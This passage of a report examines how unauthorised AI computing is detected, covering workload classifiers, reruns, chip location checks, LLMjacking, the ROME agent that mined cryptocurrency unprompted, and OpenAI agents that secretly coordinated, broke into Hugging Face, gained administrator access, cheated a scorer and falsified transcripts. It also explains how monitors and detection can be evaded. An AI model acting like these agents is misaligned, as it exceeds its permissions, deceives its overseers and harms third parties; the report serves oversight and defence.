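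Earlier research had reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only with users who were not trying to hide anything. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari ran such a test over five rounds, with 20 families of disguised training. Their classifier detected an average of 95.2 per cent of disguised training of a kind it had not seen before. The average fell to 92.2 per cent when the test included attackers who had studied a copy of the classifier, and one of those attacks produced the lowest detection rate, 43 per cent. When disguised training ran on several chips at once, the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of it.

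The method also adds little overhead. An alternative that reads more detailed counters can distinguish different kinds of inference, but it adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, which no data centre would accept for continuous monitoring.

### What the accuracy figure leaves out

As with satellite images, even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when violations are rare. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and 100 of them are secretly being used for training. The classifier would flag about 99 of the 100, along with about 303 chips doing other work, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by waiting, since a serious training run occupies many chips for weeks and most chance errors don't last. But an unusual, legitimate program might trigger the alarm every time it runs. The classifier gives a probability, so a regulator could also choose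 a stricter or looser cut-off.

The test runs used at most eight chips, all in one machine, whereas a training run would need 33,000 chips to cross California's threshold in three months. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be distinctive because the chips in them communicate so much, which is plausible but untested. They did not test chips from Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei, or inference servers with many simultaneous users, which most AI companies run.

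The listed training runs also include no reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Developers now use this method heavily. Much of its computation is ordinary inference, so a classifier would have to recognise the occasional model updates in between.

The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud company can trust them if it controls the machine and its customer controls only the programs running on it. But an operator who owns the machine could send false readings to a foreign inspector. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an owner would require protected readings, a signature on the data from a key inside the chip, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Rahman works at MIRI, whose staff wrote the treaty that would depend on this kind of monitoring, so a test by researchers with no stake in the treaty would be valuable.

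A power meter outside the computer can partly check the power readings reported by the chip. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on one desktop machine, using a smart plug as the meter. For undisguised work, each additional watt reported by the chip corresponded to about 0.97 additional watts at the plug. Some attempts to disguise work made the rest of the computer use more power, which showed at the plug but not in the chip's readings.

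### Other ways to check a declared site

The table compares classification with the other main checks. The ratings for cloud records and classification are Ansari's, and those for reruns, certificates, network taps and inspectors follow Baker and colleagues.

| Check | What it can show | What inspectors must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records and identity checks | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | The cloud provider and the customer's documents | Records in use, wider identity checks soon |
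| Workload classification | Whether a chip is training | The chip's readings and the monitoring software | Usable with cooperative users, soon against others |
| Rerunning samples of work | That declared work took place as described | A secure set of computers for the reruns | Needs research |
| Certificates from the chip | Which program and model the chip loaded | The chip's designer, manufacturer and software | Some parts in use, the whole needs research |
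| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Devices that both sides have examined | Needs research |
| Location reports | Roughly where a chip is | A secret key in the chip and the servers that contact it | In use on some Nvidia chips |
| Inspectors and interviews | Whether the equipment and the staff's accounts match the declaration | The host country's cooperation and the staff's honesty | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |

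Baker and colleagues wrote their paper for rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that the technical checks could still be circumvented until much more research is done. They recommend combining several checks so that one failure does not ruin the system.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

A classifier can tell inspectors that a chip is training, but not which model or on what data. To check that, they can repeat part of the work. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

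1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the parameters it holds. This is a short code that changes if any parameter does.
2. The developer keeps the data, the program and saved versions of the model from throughout the run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows where each fingerprint belongs in the declared run, and the inspectors rerun that stretch from the last saved version to see whether they get the same result.

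A verifier can detect misreporting by rerunning a fairly small sample of the computation. If the developer has misdescribed 1 per cent of the stretches in a run, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one misdescribed stretch. For a run of 10^26 FLOP divided into 10,000 equal stretches, rerunning 300 would take 3 per cent of the original computation. That is still 3,000 chip-months, or three months' work for 1,000 H100s, and both sides would have to trust the computers that did it.

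Repeating a calculation on AI chips often gives slightly different numbers, because the chips round their results and may add them up in a different order. Inspectors who rerun part of a developer's computation therefore have to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer could try to exploit. Baker and colleagues list how to detect data and programs made to fool a partial rerun as an open research problem.

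Inspectors could check inference in the same way. The operator would record each request and answer, along with the random choices made in producing the answer, and a secure computer would rerun a sample of the requests on the declared model. A match would be good evidence that this model produced the answer. The check would not detect work that the operator left out of the records.

To find undeclared work, inspectors would use power meters and other sensors to estimate what the chips could have done, then compare that with the declared total. The estimate would have to be very precise. At 40 per cent of top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP a month. If inspectors could estimate the total only to within 10 per cent, they might overlook 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues bans training. Baker and colleagues list another open problem, which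 is predicting how efficiently a given program should run and how much power it should draw.

### Letting a chip run only an approved model

A chip could also produce evidence of which model it is loading. Many chips already have "secure boot", which lets them start only with software that carries a valid signature. That software could calculate a fingerprint of the model before loading it, and the chip could sign the result with a secret key. Inspectors would compare the fingerprint with those of approved models. With further controls, the chip could refuse to load any model that isn't approved.

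Baker and colleagues think that monitoring features inside the chip could eventually give the most accurate results, but these features are also the hardest to trust. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that an American company had not built hidden access into the design, and an American inspector would have to trust Huawei in the same way. Inspectors could scan samples of the finished chip and compare them with a published design, but nobody can do this reliably at scale. Chips without adequate security might have to be replaced.

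Ansari describes three ways to measure or limit the amount of computation a chip does:

- Designers could spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. At 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, these would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors.
- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure could supervise everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Engineers could protect it more easily, but it might slow the chip down.
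- Regulators could use the performance counters that H100s already have. This is the cheapest option and the easiest to tamper with, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults.

Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and sealed processors where more is at stake. Neither of the new designs has a working prototype.

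### Limiting and reading the network

Limits on network speed could allow inference while making large training runs impractical. If several groups of chips each held a copy of a model with 1 trillion parameters, training it together in the usual way would require them to exchange about 2 terabytes of corrections to the parameters after each step. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take almost four and a half hours, so 10,000 steps would take about five years. Users' questions and the model's answers need only a tiny fraction of that capacity.

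Inspectors could confirm such a limit by examining the cables and switches, without seeing the model. The limit would not stop a large enough group of chips from training on its own, and training methods that exchange data less often would also weaken it. President Biden's revoked order used network capacity differently, as part of a reporting threshold. Companies had to report clusters that had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s.

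A network tap copies the traffic between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres without redesigning the chips. According to Baker and colleagues, though, the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip, and engineers still have to develop software that can verify from the traffic that a cluster ran the declared work and nothing else.

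Inspectors on site can start sooner because they need little new technology. They can count the machines, ask to see maintenance records and interview engineers separately, though loyal or frightened staff may not tell the truth.

### Location checks in products and in law

Location reporting has moved fastest of these checks from proposals into use. The usual method sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds came from no more than about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a message sent from there. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The chip also has to sign the reply with its own key, or another machine nearby could answer for it.

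Nvidia's version is a free program called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, it began as an optional tool that customers installed themselves, mainly to spot overheating and faults. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the program estimates location from server data and communication delays. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the program for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The records are for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips are where they should be.

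The program covers more than 100,000 chips so far, perhaps half a per cent of the world's stock. The announcement does not extend the requirement to American cloud companies or to businesses that run their own chips. According to daily.dev, the program's cryptographic check that a chip is genuine works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it does not cover the H100. The program is also limited to monitoring, and TechSpot reports that Nvidia cannot use it to switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country.

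In the United States, the Chip Security Act would legally require this kind of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the main options as inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to maintain that the requirements are infeasible, at least for new chips.

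The bill was close to passing in early December. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Scott's was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But the measures were not yet law as of 4 December.

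The final requirement may be fairly weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets the department choose the method. One permitted method is a "periodic" inspection, and Rehman objects that this word does not require surprise visits, so an owner with missing chips could prepare for the inspectors. A signal from the chip would be harder to prepare for, but the department does not have to choose that method.

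### Finding out who is using a rented chip

A chip can be where its owner says it is while somebody in another country uses it over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules against this remote access. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that data centres abroad now need a licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the measure used in American export rules, so the limit is around 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

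Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the rules also require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Enforcing the rules requires cloud companies to know who their customers are. Faisal adds that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for a customer list before it allocates chips to them.

Ansari considers identity checks technically simple for any one provider. The provider confirms who owns and runs the customer's business and what the chips are for. It can also add up the customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at any data or programs.

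A customer who spreads the work over several providers might stay below the warning level at each. Regulators could add the totals together, but every provider would have to report, and regulators would need to know which of the customer's chip-hours were used for training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a practical way to identify those hours, because the cloud companies control the machines and can trust the readings.

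### Why falling thresholds matter less here

A training run on only 100 chips may be impossible to spot from outside, but the readings from each chip still differ between training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari ran all their tests on eight chips or fewer, so their results are more relevant to small runs than to the huge ones that regulators worry about now.

Reruns can also still detect forbidden work when it makes up a smaller share of a site's activity. If that share falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, inspectors have to check about 3,000 stretches instead of 300 for the same chance of catching it. They could make each stretch a tenth as long, so that the reruns need no more computation in total, but the developer would have to store ten times as many saved versions of the model. Adding up a site's total computation is less reliable, because a small enough run falls within the margin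 of error.

Detection would become harder again if a dangerous model needed only one chip, the end point Barnett describes. Disguised training on a single chip escaped the classifier about 6 per cent of the time, even without inside knowledge of the classifier, but almost never did so on several chips.

Old chips are a more immediate problem. Every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides the nine readings, but older chips lack the security features that would stop an owner from falsifying the readings. Taps and external sensors could help at large sites. For gaming chips, the obstacle is mostly political. The classifier worked on the three gaming models in the study, but most proposals exempt consumer hardware, and few governments would want to monitor home computers. Yet the Axel Labs machine needed only one gaming chip to run a large model.

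The number of owners would also rise. The nearly 6 million H100-equivalents not held by the five largest owners could form up to 60,000 clusters of 100. Software could collect readings from all of them at little cost, but inspecting each cluster in person once a year would take 600 teams if each team managed 100 visits a year.

These checks do little to detect dangerous inference. A chip produces the same kind of readings whether its open-weight model is writing attacks on a browser or advertisements. A certificate can show which model the chip loaded, but many models can do both. To learn the purpose, inspectors would have to read the requests and answers or have another AI system read them. That would be much more intrusive than checking for training, and the owner of a self-hosted system would have strong reason to refuse.

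### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to object even to checks on training. A model's parameters may be worth billions of dollars, and companies closely guard their training data and methods. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed verification system could expose this information, hold back innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it.

Rahman and Tajdari reply that their nine readings reveal only physical effects. This is a strong point in their favour, but it doesn't make the readings harmless. They cite an earlier study in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. One reading a second gives far less detail than those researchers had, but a competitor could still learn when a company started a large run and how long it lasted. Regulators could reduce the risk by analysing the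 readings on site and passing on only the result.

Rerunning a computation to check it requires the model and data themselves. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on small clusters that both sides could physically guard, with inspectors seeing only whether the results matched. These clusters would be obvious targets for spies, so their security would matter as much as that of the developer's own data centre. The proposal would also limit verification to large users of computing power, which would exempt universities and small companies. Fewer of them would be exempt if governments had to lower the threshold for what counts as large.

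Location checks provide less information but have caused more diplomatic trouble. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that Chinese authorities have accused Nvidia of building hidden access into its chips, which the company denies. The part of Fleet Intelligence that runs on customers' machines is open source, so customers can check what it sends. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that Beijing also objects to the wider export measures. If one country runs an inspection system for its own export controls, the other is unlikely to accept it as neutral.

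A neocloud that gives Nvidia its customer list for identity checks tells a powerful supplier who its clients are and how much they plan to buy. An independent body could hold the lists instead and release a name only when a customer crossed a threshold. Honest customers would still face delays. Martin quotes a server seller whose clients in Malaysia had already passed background checks and must now go through another layer of compliance. The seller was nevertheless willing to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those clients get their chips.

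## Whether stolen or diverted computing power gets noticed

The owner of stolen or diverted computing power can read all the bills and logs, so unauthorised computing should be easier to detect there than at a site whose operator is trying to deceive an inspector. There are detailed accounts of three kinds of case: criminals who stole access to AI models, an experimental agent called ROME that mined cryptocurrency on its training chips, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Someone noticed every time, but not always the owner, and some of the earliest warnings led to nothing.

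### Criminals with somebody else's AI account

In May 2024 Sysdig, a cloud-security company, reported that criminals were using stolen cloud credentials (account passwords and digital keys) to run AI models at the account owners' expense. It named the practice "LLMjacking", after large language models. Sysdig also found signs of a relay program that passes customers' requests through a pool of stolen accounts, which suggests the thieves meant to sell access to other criminals.

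Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose $46,000 a day. This is a worst case, not a bill that anybody received. It assumes that the thief uses Anthropic's Claude 2 up to the account's limit of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that losses could exceed $100,000 a day if attackers used a more expensive model.

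Sysdig's researchers discovered the theft from logs. The intruders had first sent a deliberately invalid request, because the type of error it returned showed whether the account could use the model. Such a test adds nothing to the bill, but Amazon's activity log records the error, and Sysdig published a rule that triggers an alarm when it appears. A company that watches its log can therefore catch a thief before the charges begin. The intruders also checked whether the victim was recording the content of requests. The relay program's developers say it avoids Amazon accounts that record this content, so turning the recording on may deter some thieves.

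By early 2026 the thefts had become a trade. In *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) describes sellers who scan the internet for unprotected AI services, test the quality of the access and resell it through Telegram and Discord. She advises security staff, not just accountants, to look at sudden increases in AI spending. This is sensible because an accountant who sees only the total may mistake theft for growing use by colleagues. A security adviser quoted by MSSP Alert warns that unusual logins or jumps in resource use may be the only obvious signs of theft.

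The owner of a private server does not even get a bill for a thief's use of it. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, describes an attacker who found a model server open to the internet and used it to make the decisions in an automated hacking tool. The tool ran for about eight and a half hours starting on 12 June 2026 and for another six and a half on 14 June. All its targets were practice systems, so the attacker was probably still developing the tool.

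Sysdig could watch this server, and the tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could read how it worked. An ordinary owner would have seen only a busier machine and an open connection, and would hardly have noticed the cost. Even if the server had run an H100 at full load for all 15 hours, and cooling and other equipment had doubled the power used, the electricity would have cost about $2 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Clark adds that an owner who leaves a server open to strangers is probably not watching it. Researchers have counted about 175,000 open servers running the same software, Ollama, in more than 130 countries.

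### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an AI agent for programming and similar tasks, trained partly by reinforcement learning on its own attempts at them. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' technical report, says they were called together early one morning because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of forbidden traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic came from attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

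The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the alerts matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent itself had started the actions. Mining was not requested or needed for any task.

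The developers give no figures for how long the mining lasted or how many chips it used. They write that it took computing power away from training and raised their costs, but neither effect alerted them, possibly because chip use in this kind of training is already uneven. The model's attempts at tasks account for roughly 70 per cent of the cost, and many chips are underused while the slowest attempts finish. An agent that mined in those gaps would barely slow the training.

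Mining is also fairly easy to recognise from outside, because a miner normally has to exchange data with other computers on the internet. If the agent had used the chips for work that stayed inside the data centre, the firewall would have had much less to flag. The developers would then have needed another check, such as software that classifies what each chip is doing.

### The OpenAI agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on chips that OpenAI had allocated to a test of their hacking skills. Their models' parameters stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout, and the agents' commands were computed there and carried out on Hugging Face's servers.

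*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates how many agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were looking for a way to cheat the test's automatic scorer.

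The amount of computing the agents used would not have exposed them, because heavy use of chips was expected. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, because the company wanted to measure their maximum ability. The table lists the signs that did appear, which were of other kinds.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | What people did |
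|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | A shared software service failed under the agents' activity | Responders found that agents had taken it over, and rebuilt it |
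| 13–16 July | Hugging Face's monitoring flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face removed the intruder and published an account |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests involving access rights | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI took 69 days to connect its models with the break-in, counting from 12 May, when an agent left the first note for other agents during a training run. The alarm of 27 June was probably the best missed opportunity, since it came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and responders identified the right test within their own company. The alarm may have looked harmless because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

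The outage got more attention because the service had stopped working. Responders removed the agents' access, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Engineers have a strong reason to investigate an outage, but much less reason to keep investigating once the service is running again.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its software uses a language model to sort security signals, and several signals together indicated a break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its servers had begun leaking secret data early on Saturday 11 July. The company detected the intrusion the following week and published its account that Thursday, so detection took between two and five days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder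 within minutes on any day of the week.

On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's security tool issued an alert that led to the discovery of the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by then the agents had administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company could have linked the agents to the break-in so quickly on its own.

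OpenAI could end the activity by shutting down its own machines because the parameters had not left them. It could not have done so in a full escape. By 23 July, it reported that it had stopped all work involving this family of models and locked the parameters away. Six days later, it found and shut down another version that had been running with little traffic. So an owner can overlook a model for several days even while searching its own data centres.

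Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident, so the account of the missed warnings is the company's own. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI also adjusted its monitors for the investigation knowing what had happened, so detecting this incident is an easier test than detecting a new one.

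### What made people act

In all these cases, the records contained far more than anyone noticed at the time. ROME's developers already had the training logs that explained the firewall's alerts. OpenAI had the agents' messages and reasoning, and Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Security alerts led people to check the records, though a single alert was not always enough. In the ROME and OpenAI cases, the bill was not the first sign of unauthorised computing.

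Part of the problem was that systems judged events one at a time. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that staff would not have escalated any of the agents' early probes on its own. OpenAI announced after the incident that it had begun to evaluate an agent's whole sequence of actions. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard says this should have been standard already.

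OpenAI's monitors are now also meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This pause rule would have applied on 27 June only if the network scan had seemed severe enough.

### How cheaper AI hides a theft in the bill

In Sysdig's worst case, an attacker uses 2.88 billion Claude 2 tokens a day, at a cost of $46,080. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is far more capable, but the same number of tokens, half read and half written, would cost about $1,080 at its off-peak prices. A large company could easily miss that amount.

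How long a company takes to notice depends on how much its bill varies anyway. Suppose that it spends $10,000 a day on AI on average, and that the total typically varies by $1,000 from day to day (one standard deviation). An intruder adds *x* dollars a day. After *n* days the theft has added *n* × *x*, while the random variation in the total has grown only to $1,000 × √*n*, if the days are independent. If the company investigates once the excess is three times the random variation, the theft shows up after

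*n* = (3 × $1,000 ÷ *x*)² days

When the stolen work becomes ten times cheaper, detection takes a hundred times as long. The next table shows this for an intruder who keeps doing the same work, which costs $5,000 a day now, as prices fall. The two rates of price decline are the ends of the main range that Gundlach and colleagues found.

| Yearly fall in price | Now | After one year | After two years |
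|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $5,000 a day, noticed in 1 day | $1,000 a day, noticed in 9 days | $200 a day, noticed in about 7 months |
| 10-fold | $5,000 a day, noticed in 1 day | $500 a day, noticed in 36 days | $50 a day, noticed in almost 10 years |

The calculation assumes that the company keeps spending $10,000 a day and buys more AI as it gets cheaper. If it bought only as many tokens as before, its own bill would shrink along with the intruder's, and the theft would be as easy to notice as before. Total spending on AI has risen while prices have fallen, so constant spending is the more realistic assumption. A company whose use is growing would probably need even longer to notice the theft, because it has no stable average to compare with.

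A small self-sustaining agent could already hide this way if it stole its computing power. The blog-writing agent in the earlier example needs about $60 of inference a day at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, and a theft of that size would take almost seven years to show up in this company's bill. Criminals who resell access use more, and Sysdig observes that they have no incentive to be efficient because somebody else pays. But their relay programs can spread the load across many stolen accounts. Divided among 100 accounts, $5,000 a day is $50 each.

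An itemised bill is much more useful than a total for detecting theft. In 2024 Sysdig saw thieves trying to enable models that were not yet available in the victim's account. The first charge for a model that nobody at the company requested is suspicious even if it is only a few cents.

### What still gives an intruder away

Cheaper AI does not make network traffic or logins harder to notice. ROME's mining triggered the firewall because of where the data went, regardless of what the computing time was worth. At OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Routinely checking administrator accounts against the staff list could have revealed them without any knowledge of AI.

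Owners can also set traps. SANS recommends fake credentials and fake systems, which an AI agent cannot easily tell from real ones. Legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so an attempt to use one is much stronger evidence of unauthorised use than an unusual amount of traffic. OpenAI plans to add such traps.

These signals have weaknesses too. In the case Clark describes, the attacker connected from ordinary home internet addresses, which changed between sessions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used some valid credentials that users had accidentally made public. A login with a valid credential looks normal unless something else about it is odd. An AI system that a company has deliberately given wide access would be even harder to recognise, because it would not need to break in.

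An intruder may also alter the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI states that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors finally read, and that agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer more than human reviewers. A more careful agent might aim at the reviewers. Records kept by another party, such as the cloud company's firewall logs or an attack victim's own logs, are valuable because the agent would have to break into a second system to change them.

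Cheaper AI also helps the owner by lowering the cost of analysing logs. Hugging Face's AI agents analysed the 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. If analysis costs a tenth as much next year, an owner can check ten times as many records for the same money. Although the theft becomes harder to spot in the bill, it may be easier to find in the logs if the owner keeps them and acts on the results.

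### Cases that nobody has found

The known cases cannot show what share of thefts and diversions of computing power goes unnoticed, because a case becomes known only if somebody notices it and reports it publicly.

Some misuse escapes notice at the time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past model runs and found forms of cheating it had previously missed. In one, an agent had broken into the part of a test environment that held the reference answer and copied the answer. The agent was rewarded for this, so the training reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically, which would at least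 show how many they find when they look. Most companies that rent or own AI chips have far fewer security staff than these developers, and many have never done a review like OpenAI's.

The known cases are also likely to be the ones that were easiest to notice. ROME's mining sent suspicious traffic through a firewall, OpenAI's agents crashed a service and attacked another company, and thieves who sell access have to advertise it. An agent that used 1 per cent of a cluster's idle time and contacted nobody outside would not have been exposed in any of these ways.
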